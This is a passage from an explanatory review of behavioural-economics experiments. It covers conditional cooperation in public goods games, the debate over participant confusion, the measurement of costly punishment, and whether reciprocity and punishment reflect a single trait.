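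In the original study, 22 of the 44 students were conditional cooperators and 13 were free riders. Six had hump-shaped schedules, which means they roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly in every row. The rest of the conditional cooperators mostly gave less than the others, as Elena does, which Fischbacher and colleagues call a self-serving bias.

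Later studies broadly agree. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, applied one set of definitions to 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but hardly anyone gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did. Most of this evidence comes from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, compared 20 WEIRD samples with five from elsewhere. Conditional cooperators averaged 59 per cent of participants in the WEIRD samples and 51 per cent in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Free riders averaged 12 and 21 per cent, a difference that was just statistically significant, though five samples are weak evidence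 about the rest of the world.

### What people want and what they expect

A conditional cooperator's contribution depends on her schedule and on what she expects the others to give. If Elena expects them to give 15 tokens, she gives 8, and if she expects 5, she gives 4. If she expects nothing, she gives nothing, and an observer who saw only her contribution would take her for a free rider. The schedule avoids this mistake because each row specifies the others' contribution, so Elena doesn't have to guess it.

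Measuring schedules and expectations separately can help explain why one group cooperates more than another. Weber, Beranek and colleagues collected both in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. The Americans and British contributed more than the Moroccans and Turks, but the schedules were similar in all four countries. Most of the difference arose because the Moroccans and Turks expected others to contribute less. A tester who compared only contributions would have mistaken these lower expectations for less willingness to cooperate.

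The name of a game can have a similar effect. Fehr and Schurtenberger report in *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation* that people cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when it is called the "Community Game" than when it is called the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappears when the players move in turn. The second mover already knows what her partner did, so the name can't raise her expectations. The name seems to change what people expect their partners to do rather than how they want to respond.

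Expectations may also explain why contributions usually fall when a group plays repeatedly. Suppose four people each give 60 per cent of what they expect each of the others to give, and expect the others to repeat their last contribution. If everyone starts by giving 10 tokens, they give 6 in the second round, 3.6 in the third and about 2.2 in the fourth, even though their preferences haven't changed. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to this wish to give somewhat less than others.

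### Stability and prediction

If a schedule measures a trait, people should fill it in the same way on different occasions. Fischbacher and colleagues asked their students to fill in a second, hypothetical table in a questionnaire after the experiment and got almost identical answers. This is weak evidence, since people can remember what they wrote a short time ago. Weber, Weisel and Gächter cite further evidence that schedules are stable over time. Levati and Zultan's *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism* studied a game where people could add contributions in real time, and found that conditional cooperation persisted even as total contributions fell. The expectations account predicts this, but the result covers only one session, and a trait should last for months or years.

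Schedules predict later choices moderately well, but they are only a rough guide to what one person will do in one game. Weber, Weisel and Gächter had people fill in a schedule, then play a new one-shot game and state what they expected the others to contribute. Of the conditional cooperators, 66 per cent contributed within 2 tokens of the amount in their schedule for that expectation. Someone choosing at random would do so at most 24 per cent of the time, since that range covers no more than five of the 21 possible contributions. Of the free riders, 81 per cent contributed nothing, as their schedules implied. When the players could punish one another, both figures were 59 per cent. Free riders have a selfish reason to contribute under that threat, so departing from their schedules need not mean their preferences had changed. But in a second study, only 52 per cent of conditional cooperators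 and 41 per cent of free riders acted within 2 tokens of their schedules.

Fehr and Schurtenberger describe a study outside the laboratory, which found that Ethiopian communities with more conditional cooperators looked after their shared resources better. However, conditional cooperation doesn't appear in every game. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), players saw what a sample of earlier players had done, but their cooperation rates did not differ significantly according to whether all, some or none of the sample had cooperated.

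### Why giving less is not punishment

A slope combines giving more to people who contribute with giving less to people who don't. Suppose Farid gives 7 tokens more than Elena in every row, and the experimenter asks both for a second schedule, in which a lottery has fixed the other three members' contributions.

| Others' average contribution | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena, when the others chose | 0 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
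| Elena, when a lottery chose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Farid, when the others chose | 7 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Farid, when a lottery chose | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Elena and Farid both have a slope of 0.6 when the others choose how much to contribute, and both are conditional cooperators. Elena gives nothing to people who have made no choice and up to 13 tokens to people who chose to contribute. She gets back 0.4 tokens for each token she contributes, so she gives up as many as 7.8 tokens to return their kindness, which is positive reciprocity. Farid gives everything to people who have made no choice, so he can't give more when others are kind, and his score for positive reciprocity is 0. His slope comes entirely from giving less to people who chose to give less.

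Farid's response isn't negative reciprocity either, because he gains from it. When the others contribute nothing, he withholds 13 tokens he would otherwise have given. Each of the others loses 5.2 tokens, but Farid gains 7.8. He might not spend any tokens to hurt a free rider, and the experimenter has to add a punishment stage to find out.

When the others contribute nothing, a selfish player gives nothing, and so does Elena. Someone who wanted revenge would do the same, because the schedule allows no harsher response than giving zero, which is also the most profitable choice.

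This method can't distinguish people who punish from people who don't. Ana returns favours and never retaliates, so her schedule rises and she counts as a conditional cooperator, as does someone who returns favours and also retaliates. Ben retaliates but never returns a favour, so he writes 0 in every row and counts as a free rider, as does someone who does neither. In *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018) found that a sizable share of free riders punish when a game lets them.

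Even the positive half of the slope may not be reciprocity, because someone who dislikes being ahead of others can produce a rising schedule without caring how they behaved. Suppose the other three members give x tokens each and she gives g. Everyone earns the same from the project, so if g is less than x, she finishes x − g tokens ahead of each of them. Giving one more token costs her 0.6 tokens and narrows the gap by 1. If she dislikes each token of advantage more than losing 0.6 tokens, she keeps giving until she matches them. She stops there because giving more would cost her tokens and put her behind. Her slope is exactly 1 even though her positive reciprocity is zero, since she would give the same amounts if a lottery had fixed the others' contributions.

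*What drives conditional cooperation in public good games* adds that people may conform to what others do, misunderstand the game, or be drawn towards whatever number they see in the row (anchoring). The study separates such influences by varying how the others' contributions are determined.

### The dispute over confusion

The most debated problem is that participants may misunderstand the game. Each token contributed always loses the contributor 0.6, whatever the others give. Some participants may nevertheless think that the contribution that earns them the most depends on what the others give, as it does in games where a project pays off only if enough people support it. Someone who makes this mistake may fill in a rising schedule purely out of self-interest.

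Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West pressed this objection in 2016 with an experiment in which people played with computers. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the test on a much larger scale. Each of 845 participants filled in one schedule for a group of people and another for a group of three computers, which contributed at random. The instructions explained that choices in the computer group affected only the participant's own earnings, and participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were playing only with computers.

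| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution across the schedule | 6.8 tokens | 6.0 tokens |

Most participants, 65 per cent, cooperated conditionally with both people and computers. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with people and gave the computers nothing, as one would expect of a reciprocator who understands the game. The result didn't depend on which group came first, or on participants having empty boxes to fill in. When the experimenters filled in every row with 0 in advance, 70 per cent of participants still changed at least one entry to give the computers something.

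Nobody benefits from a contribution to a group of computers, so altruism, inequality aversion and reciprocity give no reason to make one. Subtracting the computer baseline of 6.0 tokens from the average contribution of 6.8 leaves 0.8 tokens, or about 12 per cent of the average, for all three motives together.

That conclusion holds only if people treat the computers as computers. They may cooperate out of habit, having learned from daily life that matching others usually benefits them, or they may not believe the instructions. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* acknowledges both possibilities but points out that they also undermine the results from games between people. A habit that leads people to match computers when they gain nothing from it may also lead them to match strangers in a one-shot game. Such a habit could still be a stable trait, but it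 would not be positive reciprocity if people matched a computer's random numbers as readily as another person's generosity.

One reply is that better instructions remove the confusion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, let people play only after they had answered every quiz question correctly. They then asked how much a player should contribute to benefit most herself if the others had put in a total of 30 tokens. The correct answer is 0, and at most 4 per cent got it wrong.

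Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object that 74 per cent of participants in the second of Wang's two experiments failed a question from the 2016 study. The question asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. Wang and colleagues did not consider it directly relevant, but someone who fully understands the game should answer both this question and Wang's own correctly. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players may think their own contribution can influence what others give in the same round. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between failing the question and people's types, but with 72 participants they could easily have missed one. In a study of 2,042 people by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, about 40 per cent got a question like Wang's wrong even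 after a quiz, and the confused participants differed in their types from the rest.

In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback, so they can't show that their quiz reduced confusion. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues maintain that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

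Two other experiments are harder to reconcile with the critics' view. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, researchers told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on their schedules, contributions or expectations. If most people filled in rising schedules only because they had misjudged what would earn them the most, telling them should have made those schedules noticeably flatter.

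Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, changed the payoffs instead. Alongside the usual game, they used three versions in which the most profitable contribution was above zero and giving less than that amount hurt both the contributor and the group. Someone who copied others without thinking would copy even these low contributions. Most people who had matched others token for token in the usual game did not. Confusion therefore can't explain why most of these people matched others, though it may still explain the behaviour of many weaker conditional cooperators.

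The critics also offer another explanation for the decline in contributions, which is that confused players may start too high and then learn from their earnings that giving less pays better. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compared the two explanations using data from 237 published games and found that learning fitted the rate of decline best. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they also saw what the others had given. If disappointed expectations alone drove the decline, it should depend on players seeing the others' contributions.

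The dispute was still open in January 2026, when *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on repeated public goods games, cited work from both sides. The evidence so far suggests that counting every rising schedule overstates how many people are positively reciprocal, but it doesn't show by how much. Experimenters can reduce this problem by collecting a second schedule from each person, in which a lottery sets the contributions of real group members. Someone who misunderstands the payoffs should make the same mistake in both schedules, so subtracting the second from the first would remove it.

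## What willingness to punish measures

A contribution schedule doesn't show whether someone would pay to punish, so researchers measure that separately. They usually record minimum acceptable offers in the ultimatum game, spending on second-party punishment after a public goods game, or spending on third-party punishment of unfair dictators. Harming someone costs a different amount in each measure, and motives other than negative reciprocity can raise the score on all three.

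### The price of doing harm

In experiments on second-party and third-party punishment, each token a player spends usually removes three from the person punished. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) used this ratio with students in 16 cities and let each player assign up to 10 deduction points to every other group member.

In the ultimatum game, punishment gets more expensive as offers get fairer. A responder who turns down $1 out of $10 takes $9 from the proposer for each dollar she gives up. Turning down $2 takes $4 per dollar, and turning down $4 takes only $1.50. Rejection is also all or nothing. A responder who rejects $2 and accepts $3 may be mildly annoyed by the lower offer or furious about it, and her minimum acceptable offer is the same either way. In a punishment stage, she can spend more if she is angrier.

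The price also determines how much inequality aversion can explain. Suppose each dollar spent removes h dollars from someone who is ahead. The gap narrows by h − 1 dollars, so a player whose dislike of being behind has strength α gains by punishing if

α × (h − 1) > 1

The table applies this to each measure, assuming that the player compares herself only with the person she might punish.

| Measure | Harm per $1 given up | Punishes from inequality aversion alone if α is above | Other motives that can raise the score |
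|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting $2 of $10 | $4 | 1/3 | Spite, refusing an insult |
| Rejecting $4 of $10 | $1.50 | 2 | The same |
| Second-party punishment points | $3 | 1/2 | Spite, enforcing a norm, following other punishers |
| Third-party punishment points | $3 | 1/2 | Spite, enforcing a norm, sympathy for the victim |

If the observer in a third-party game has $5 and the dictator has kept $10, she may punish him just to narrow the gap. Giving her $10 as well removes that motive. Even then, her punishment isn't negative reciprocity in the strict sense.

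Another weakness of the minimum acceptable offer is that it fully describes a responder only if she accepts every higher offer. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* tested 1,762 adults in 15 populations with the ultimatum game and the third-party punishment game. Willingness to punish varied substantially, and people in several populations were willing to punish excessive generosity. Describing a responder who rejects both $1 and $9 requires two thresholds, and only the lower one could reflect a response to unkindness.

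### Rejections that hurt only the rejecter

In the impunity game, the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does. If he offers $2 out of $10 and she refuses, he still has $8 and she has nothing. She gives up $2 without harming him and widens the gap between them from $6 to $8. In the private version, he never learns that she refused.

Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues compared these games in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009). Between 60 and 70 per cent of responders rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game, while 30 to 40 per cent did so in the impunity game and a similar share in its private version. Inequality aversion can't explain refusals in the impunity games, because refusing increases inequality. Spite and negative reciprocity can't explain them either, because refusing doesn't harm the proposer. Yamagishi's team favoured the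 explanation that anger or moral disgust leads people to refuse bad treatment whatever the immediate consequences. People who reliably react this way may benefit in the long run by becoming known for it.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, objected that participants in the private game may have thought the experimenters knew what they chose. They gave each student, in Hefei, China, an envelope containing an offer and the money. The student took it into a cubicle, removed the money to accept or left it inside to refuse, and dropped the sealed envelope into a ballot box. For some students, an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. The table shows how many of the 355 students who received 2 yuan out of 10 refused it.

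| | Proposer would learn of the refusal | Proposer would not learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Nobody watching | 52.6% | 31.3% |

More than half refused when anyone else would know, so concern for how others saw them probably explains many of the refusals. But almost a third refused when nobody else would know, and Ma and colleagues attribute those refusals to negative emotions.

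Anger may not explain all of those private refusals. The students also said, without being paid for it, how they would respond to every possible split. In the fully private condition, 35.9 per cent said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10, 7.6 per cent would refuse an even split, and 26.1 per cent would refuse 9 yuan. People don't get angry at being offered almost everything, so some of the students who would refuse 9 yuan may have disliked any lopsided split, and others may have answered carelessly.

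Other experiments found far fewer refusals. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023), 156 students in Utrecht played 48 rounds, half of them ultimatum games and half impunity games. Proposers could offer an even split or keep 80 per cent without knowing which game they were in, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Responders rejected 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and only 6.5 per cent in the impunity game. They reported more anger in the impunity game, though, so anger alone did not make them refuse.

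It isn't clear why the results differ so much. Yamagishi had suggested that an earlier experiment found few refusals because its instructions avoided the words "accept" and "reject", but Buskens and colleagues used those words and still found few. They point out that researchers in the studies with high refusal rates often controlled the offers themselves, so responders may have doubted that their decisions affected a real person. Repetition could matter too. A Utrecht student who refused every unfair offer would have given up about ten payments in the impunity rounds, compared with one for a student in Hefei.

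About half of ultimatum rejections in Yamagishi's 2009 experiments, and about a fifth in the Utrecht data, may come from people who would have refused even if it hurt nobody else. A raw rejection rate therefore overstates how many people want to punish, by an amount that depends on the experiment. The difference in rejection rates between the two games is more consistent, at about 30 percentage points in Yamagishi's experiments and 27 in Utrecht. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* also found that people rejected unfair offers more often when doing so could punish the proposer.

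Subtracting the impunity game removes refusals that have nothing to do with harm, but it leaves inequality aversion and spite in the score. A lottery baseline removes those two motives but has the opposite problem. A lottery can't insult anyone, so a person who refuses insults would still appear to be negatively reciprocal. An experimenter who wants to remove all these motives needs both comparisons. Suppose responders rejected $2 at these invented rates:

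| | A person made the offer | A lottery made the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection costs the other player $8 | 60% | 25% |
| Rejection costs the other player nothing | 30% | 5% |

Having a person make the offer adds 35 points when rejection does harm and 25 points when it doesn't. The 10-point difference is the part that depends on both unkind treatment and the power to hurt the person responsible. It may be too low, because someone who would refuse out of pride alone can't show that she also wants revenge.

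### Punishing people who contribute more

If punishment points measured only anger at free riders, generous contributors would never receive any. Herrmann and colleagues tested this with 1,120 students, who played the public goods game in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. They define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

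Antisocial punishment occurred in all 16 cities. It was rarest in Boston and most severe in Muscat, and in some cities players punished generous members as harshly as free riders. Punishment of free riders varied much less between cities. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. In the rounds with punishment, players in Boston contributed 18 of their 20 tokens on average, and players in Athens contributed 5.7. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

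Some antisocial punishment appears to be revenge. Players didn't learn who had punished them, but a free rider could guess it was a high contributor. Across the whole sample, players spent more on antisocial punishment after someone had punished them in the previous round. When each city was analyzed separately, the link was highly significant in seven and weaker or absent in the rest. When the motive is revenge, antisocial punishment is negative reciprocity aimed at the most likely punisher. A measure that counts only the punishment of free riders will miss it, but one that counts all punishment will also include spite.

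Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same*, used the same data to ask whether people who punish free riders also punish generous members. They defined generosity differently, by comparing each contribution with the group's median in that round.

| Target's contribution | Share of opportunities in which players punished | Where players did this more often, the punishment option raised contributions |
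|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 46% | More |
| At the median | 8% | Less |
| Above the median | 18% | Less |

Punishing low contributors tended to help the group, and punishing high contributors tended to harm it. Eriksson and colleagues calculated how often each player used her opportunities to punish each type of contributor, then correlated the two rates across the four members of each group. The correlation averaged 0.29 across the 182 groups where they could calculate it. The average was positive in every city, from 0.06 in Athens to 0.65 in Riyadh.

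A correlation based on four people is very noisy, but the average correlation over 182 groups was clearly above zero. It is still too small to justify the paper's title, since many people could punish only one kind of contributor. Players who misunderstood the punishment option and used it indiscriminately could also have produced a positive correlation. Eriksson and colleagues reply that such players would also have punished median contributors, and that such punishment was rare.

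Their second experiment gives a better idea of what these people were punishing. They recruited 160 participants in Sweden, mostly students, for a version in which the project doubled every contribution and shared the result equally among four members. In half of the rounds, players chose their own contributions. In the others, each player had a "vicarious donor", another member who decided how many of her 20 tokens to contribute. A generous donor helped the group at her expense, because each token he contributed on her behalf cost her half a token overall, earned him half a token and made the group as a whole one token richer.

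Players punished their donors more often for high contributions than for low ones. When everyone chose their own contributions, some players had punished low contributors but never high ones, which looks like punishing on the group's behalf. Of these players, 60 per cent punished a donor at least once for a high contribution, and only 37 per cent did so for a low one. Many of them seem to have been punishing whoever cost them money.

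The correlation between punishing low and high contributors was 0.41 in this experiment. Players who often punished other members for what those members contributed also tended to punish their donors often, with a correlation of 0.30. These results suggest that readiness to punish carries over from one situation to another, as a trait should, though a single session can't show that it lasts. Readiness to punish had little to do with generosity. In both data sets, players who contributed more when nobody could punish were not significantly more likely to punish low contributors. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012) found a similar result for rejecting low offers and helping others in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*.

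### Four motives and how to separate them

A high punishment score may come from retaliation for unkind treatment, enforcement of a norm, defence of one's status or spite. Spite here means a wish to get further ahead of others, or less far behind, whatever they did. Only retaliation is negative reciprocity. The table shows what should happen to each kind of punishment when an experimenter changes one feature of the game.

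| Motive | A lottery, not a person, caused the loss | Each token spent removes only one | Someone else was the victim | Nobody can learn who punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Stops | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Norm enforcement | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Spite | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Defence of status | Stops | Continues | Stops | Weakens |

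The second comparison provides some of the best evidence for both retaliation and spite. When each token spent on punishment removes only one token from its target, punishing can't change the gap between two players. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) tested this condition in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*. Cooperators, who had punished almost only defectors when they could change the gap, spent even more on punishment when they couldn't. They may have wanted to do a certain amount of harm, which now cost more. Defectors had also punished cooperators, but they stopped once it no longer improved their relative position. Falk and colleagues concluded that retaliation was the most important motive behind cooperators' punishment and that theories of inequality aversion could not explain it.

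Their evidence counts against inequality aversion as the only motive but doesn't separate retaliation from norm enforcement. A cooperator who punishes a defector may be avenging her own loss or upholding a rule against free riding. The vicarious donors help separate these motives, because a donor who gives generously harms the player but benefits the group. Many players punished generous donors, which supports retaliation, though they may instead have been enforcing a norm against being generous with other people's money.

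There is also evidence that people punish to enforce norms. In *Conditional punishment*, Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020) had 999 people play a prisoner's dilemma once and say how many points they would spend on punishing a partner who defected. About half could make their answer depend on how many people in an earlier group had cooperated. The earlier group had no effect on anyone's payoff, so someone who cared only about payoffs would punish the same defection equally in every case. One of the most common patterns among punishers was to punish more when cooperation had been more widespread. People who did this spent 1.6 points on average when almost nobody in the earlier group had cooperated and 6.3 when almost everybody had.

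This evidence isn't decisive, because a defection may feel like a worse personal slight when nearly everyone else cooperates. Third-party punishment is a cleaner test, since the observer hasn't been slighted. Even then, she may punish to improve the dictator's future behaviour for the benefit of others. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* questions the usual assumption that punishment must be retribution when the players won't meet again, since a punisher may want to reform an offender even if she can't gain from it.

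Defence of status is harder to isolate as a motive. The clearest evidence is that players of the impunity game in Hefei refused offers much less often in private than with an audience. Those refusals show that people give up money to defend their reputation, but they hurt nobody else, so they don't show that people punish for the same reason. Herrmann and colleagues list dominance and resentment of "do-gooders" who make others look bad among the possible reasons for antisocial punishment. Their players punished anonymously, so an audience can't explain what they did. A direct test of the status motive would vary whether others can learn who punished, while keeping the price of punishing and the harm it does the same.

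### What large samples add

People cheated by a partner usually lose money and also end up with less than the partner, and either could motivate them to punish. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, concluded that the inequality motivated punishment. *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion* (2021), a larger, pre-registered experiment with 2,426 Americans that Nichola Raihani also worked on, found that revenge was the stronger motive, though inequality still had some effect. Two of the researchers explain in The Conversation's *The urge to punish is not only about revenge* that an unfair outcome can lead people to punish someone who merely benefited from it.

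Li and colleagues also found signs of inequality aversion. A cooperator whose partner defected had 9 points, and the partner had 25. Among cooperators who punished equally whatever the earlier group had done, the most common choice was to spend 8 points, which removed 24 from the partner and left both players with 1. Defectors whose partner also defected already had the same number of points as their partner, and they very rarely spent 8. Some cooperators seem to have cared more about equality than about revenge. Revenge may be the stronger motive on average, while inequality aversion is stronger for particular people.

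*People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions* (Molleman, Kölle and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of these studies, with 4,320 participants across two main experiments. Participants played once, in groups of three. Each member could take 5 units for herself or provide 2 units to everyone, including herself. Two of the three then decided whether to pay 1 unit to remove 3 units from the third, the target. The table gives the results for the 1,336 potential punishers in the first experiment.

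| Potential punisher | Target | Who was ahead before punishment | Share who punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Defected | Target, by 5 | 24.0% |
| Defected | Defected | Neither | 10.0% |
| Defected | Cooperated | Potential punisher, by 5 | 5.7% |
| Cooperated | Cooperated | Neither | 5.5% |

About 1 in 18 people punished a target who had cooperated, whether or not they were already ahead of the target. Spite or error could explain this, but dislike of being behind could not. Defectors punished other defectors nearly twice as often, although neither was ahead. People punished most often when the target had exploited them and got ahead, which retaliation and inequality aversion could each explain. The comparison is only suggestive because people chose whether to cooperate, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Participants' answers to a questionnaire afterwards suggested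 that anger was an important driver of punishment.

Molleman and colleagues also used the strategy method to ask people whether they would punish if the other potential punisher did, and if the other did not. Almost 79 per cent of people in the first experiment said no in both cases. Among the 584 people in the two experiments who said yes at least once, 43 per cent would punish only if the other person did too, 32 per cent would punish either way, and 25 per cent would punish only if the other person did not. Whether people punish therefore depends partly on what they expect other punishers to do, just as their contributions depend on what they expect others to give. Someone who would punish only if the other person did, and who expects to punish alone, will score zero.

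The format of a test also affects how many people appear willing to punish. In the two versions of the experiment by Li and colleagues, 64 and 55 per cent of participants punished at least once, compared with 21 per cent in the first experiment by Molleman and colleagues. Li and colleagues asked everyone about a partner who had defected, described several situations and let participants punish by any amount up to 10 points. In the experiment by Molleman and colleagues, many participants faced a target who had cooperated, and the only choice was to punish by a fixed amount or not at all.

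## Do the people who return kindness also punish? Evidence from games

Researchers have often assumed that the people who return kindness are also the people who punish. A short argument lies behind the assumption:

1. Returning kindness and punishing unkindness both express one preference for fairness.
2. If they do, people who show a lot of one also show a lot of the other.
3. The games measure both.

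If all three claims are true, people who score high for returning kindness should also tend to score high for punishing. If the two scores are unrelated, at least one of the claims is false.

### Why researchers expected a link

Punishing a free rider is much like contributing to a public good, because the punisher pays and the whole group gains if the free rider contributes more afterwards. Someone who lets others fund the public good has the same reason to let others punish, so one would expect free riders not to punish.

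Weber, Weisel and Gächter describe this reasoning and show how often it is assumed in models. Several economic models, including Rabin's, use a single weight for each person's reciprocity, so a person whose weight is zero neither returns favours nor retaliates. Simulations of how cooperation evolved often include selfish people, people who cooperate without punishing, and people who do both, but not people like Ben, who punish without cooperating.

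In their review of the evidence, *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) describe the assumption as one-sided, meaning that punishers must cooperate but cooperators need not punish. This version allows for people like Ana, who return favours and never retaliate, but not for free riders who punish.

Even a genuine preference for fairness doesn't have to produce the link. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people can dislike being behind and dislike being ahead to different degrees. Take the usual public goods game, in which each token contributed costs the contributor 0.6 tokens and each token spent on punishment removes three. A player who compares herself with one other person then behaves as follows:

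| | Dislike of being behind (α) below 1/2 | α above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minds each token of advantage less than losing 0.6 tokens | Neither contributes nor punishes | Punishes but doesn't contribute |
| Minds each token of advantage more than losing 0.6 tokens | Contributes but doesn't punish | Contributes and punishes |

Ben could therefore object to unequal payoffs that leave him with less, and still never share. Weber, Weisel and Gächter point out that this is consistent with free riders who punish, as long as punishing reduces the difference in payoffs.

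### Rejected offers and returned trust

Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) compared people's choices in the ultimatum game with their choices in the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. If people reject low offers because they value fairness, those who reject them should also be more likely to share, return trust and cooperate. The study found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and any of these behaviours. The trust game result matters most here, because a dictator has no earlier act to reciprocate.

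Yamagishi and colleagues questioned participants after the game and concluded from their answers that people reject unfair offers to avoid being given an inferior status. A responder who accepts $2 out of $10 lets the proposer treat her as someone who will settle for less. She can resent that without caring about fairness in general, as refusals in the impunity game suggest. This interpretation mainly challenges the claim that the games measure both behaviours. If it is right, the missing correlation is evidence about ultimatum rejections more than about revenge. Egloff and colleagues also objected that the samples were small.

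A larger study suggests that rejecters are a mixture of two groups. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, 263 of 453 participants rejected at least one unfair offer. On an index of pro-social behaviour with an average of zero, they scored 0.04 and the other 190 scored −0.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the 144 rejecters who had also paid to punish in a third-party game averaged 0.35, so the remaining 119 must have averaged about −0.33. The study calls the 144 altruistic punishers and the 119 spiteful punishers. The gap between their averages is nearly as large as the standard deviation, or typical spread, of scores among the altruistic punishers.

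An overall correlation near zero can therefore hide two groups of rejecters, one unusually generous and one unusually selfish. The generous rejecters still don't support the one-trait argument, because what sets them apart is that they punish on behalf of someone else, which isn't negative reciprocity. Among people who retaliated only for themselves, the link with pro-social behaviour was negative.

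Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, found that people who had shown extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory did not reject unfair offers more often than a comparison group, contrary to the researchers' prediction. People who rated themselves as more altruistic on a questionnaire did reject more often, but the extraordinary altruists scored no higher on it than the comparison group. Rejection may therefore be related more to seeing oneself as altruistic than to being altruistic. Altruism isn't the same as returning favours, so this evidence bears only on the idea that punishing is a form of generosity.

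### Correlations across many games

A single pair of games may be a poor test because each game has its own peculiarities, so in 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand compared the decisions of 576 people across several one-shot games. On average, two cooperation decisions had a correlation of 0.41, and two punishment decisions had a correlation of 0.23. Correlations between a cooperation decision and a punishment decision were almost all close to zero.

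Random error in people's answers can't easily explain that pattern. If a single trait lay behind every decision, the correlation between two decisions would be the product of how strongly each depends on the trait. To match the correlation of 0.41 between cooperation decisions, that strength would have to be about 0.64 (0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41). For punishment decisions, which correlate at 0.23, it would have to be about 0.48 (0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23). A cooperation decision and a punishment decision should then correlate at about 0.31 (0.64 × 0.48). Random error has already lowered the two correlations used in this prediction, so it can't also explain a result near zero. Part of the difference may still come from the format of the games, if people answer similar-looking questions in similar ways.

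The researchers also ran a factor analysis, which looks for the fewest underlying tendencies that could produce a set of correlations. They found two, one for cooperation and one for punishment. Albrecht and colleagues quote the researchers' conclusion that cooperation and punishment may be separate phenomena with no common altruistic motive.

The one exception was a correlation of 0.15 between second-party punishment and returns in the trust game. This exception is important because the pair comes closest to comparing negative with positive reciprocity. Other cooperation decisions, such as an unconditional contribution to a public good, may reflect altruism or optimism about what others will do.

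But a correlation of 0.15 is small. If half of all people returned trust and half punished, 57.5% of those who returned trust would punish, compared with 42.5% of those who didn't. With 576 people, the margin of error is about 0.08, so the link is probably real. It may be overestimated, because it is the largest of several correlations, and the largest is usually partly due to chance. Neither measure subtracts a baseline, so both include motives other than reciprocity.

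In *Econographics*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) measured a much wider range of behaviours, 21 in all, in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They paid people according to their choices wherever possible, and measured many of the behaviours twice to correct for errors in people's answers. Eight of the measures concerned how people treat others. The researchers then used principal components analysis, which combines measures that vary together into a smaller number of scores, called components. Six components summarised all 21 behaviours, and the eight social measures fell into three of them.

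| Component | Social measures it contains |
|---|---|
| Generosity | Two measures of reciprocity, altruism, trust |
| Punishment | Punishing in a pro-social way, punishing in an antisocial way |
| Inequality aversion | Dislike of having more than another person, dislike of having less |

Measures in the generosity component correlated with one another at 0.34 to 0.86, while correlations between different clusters of measures were low. People who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability were more generous but punished less, which would be surprising if both came from one trait.

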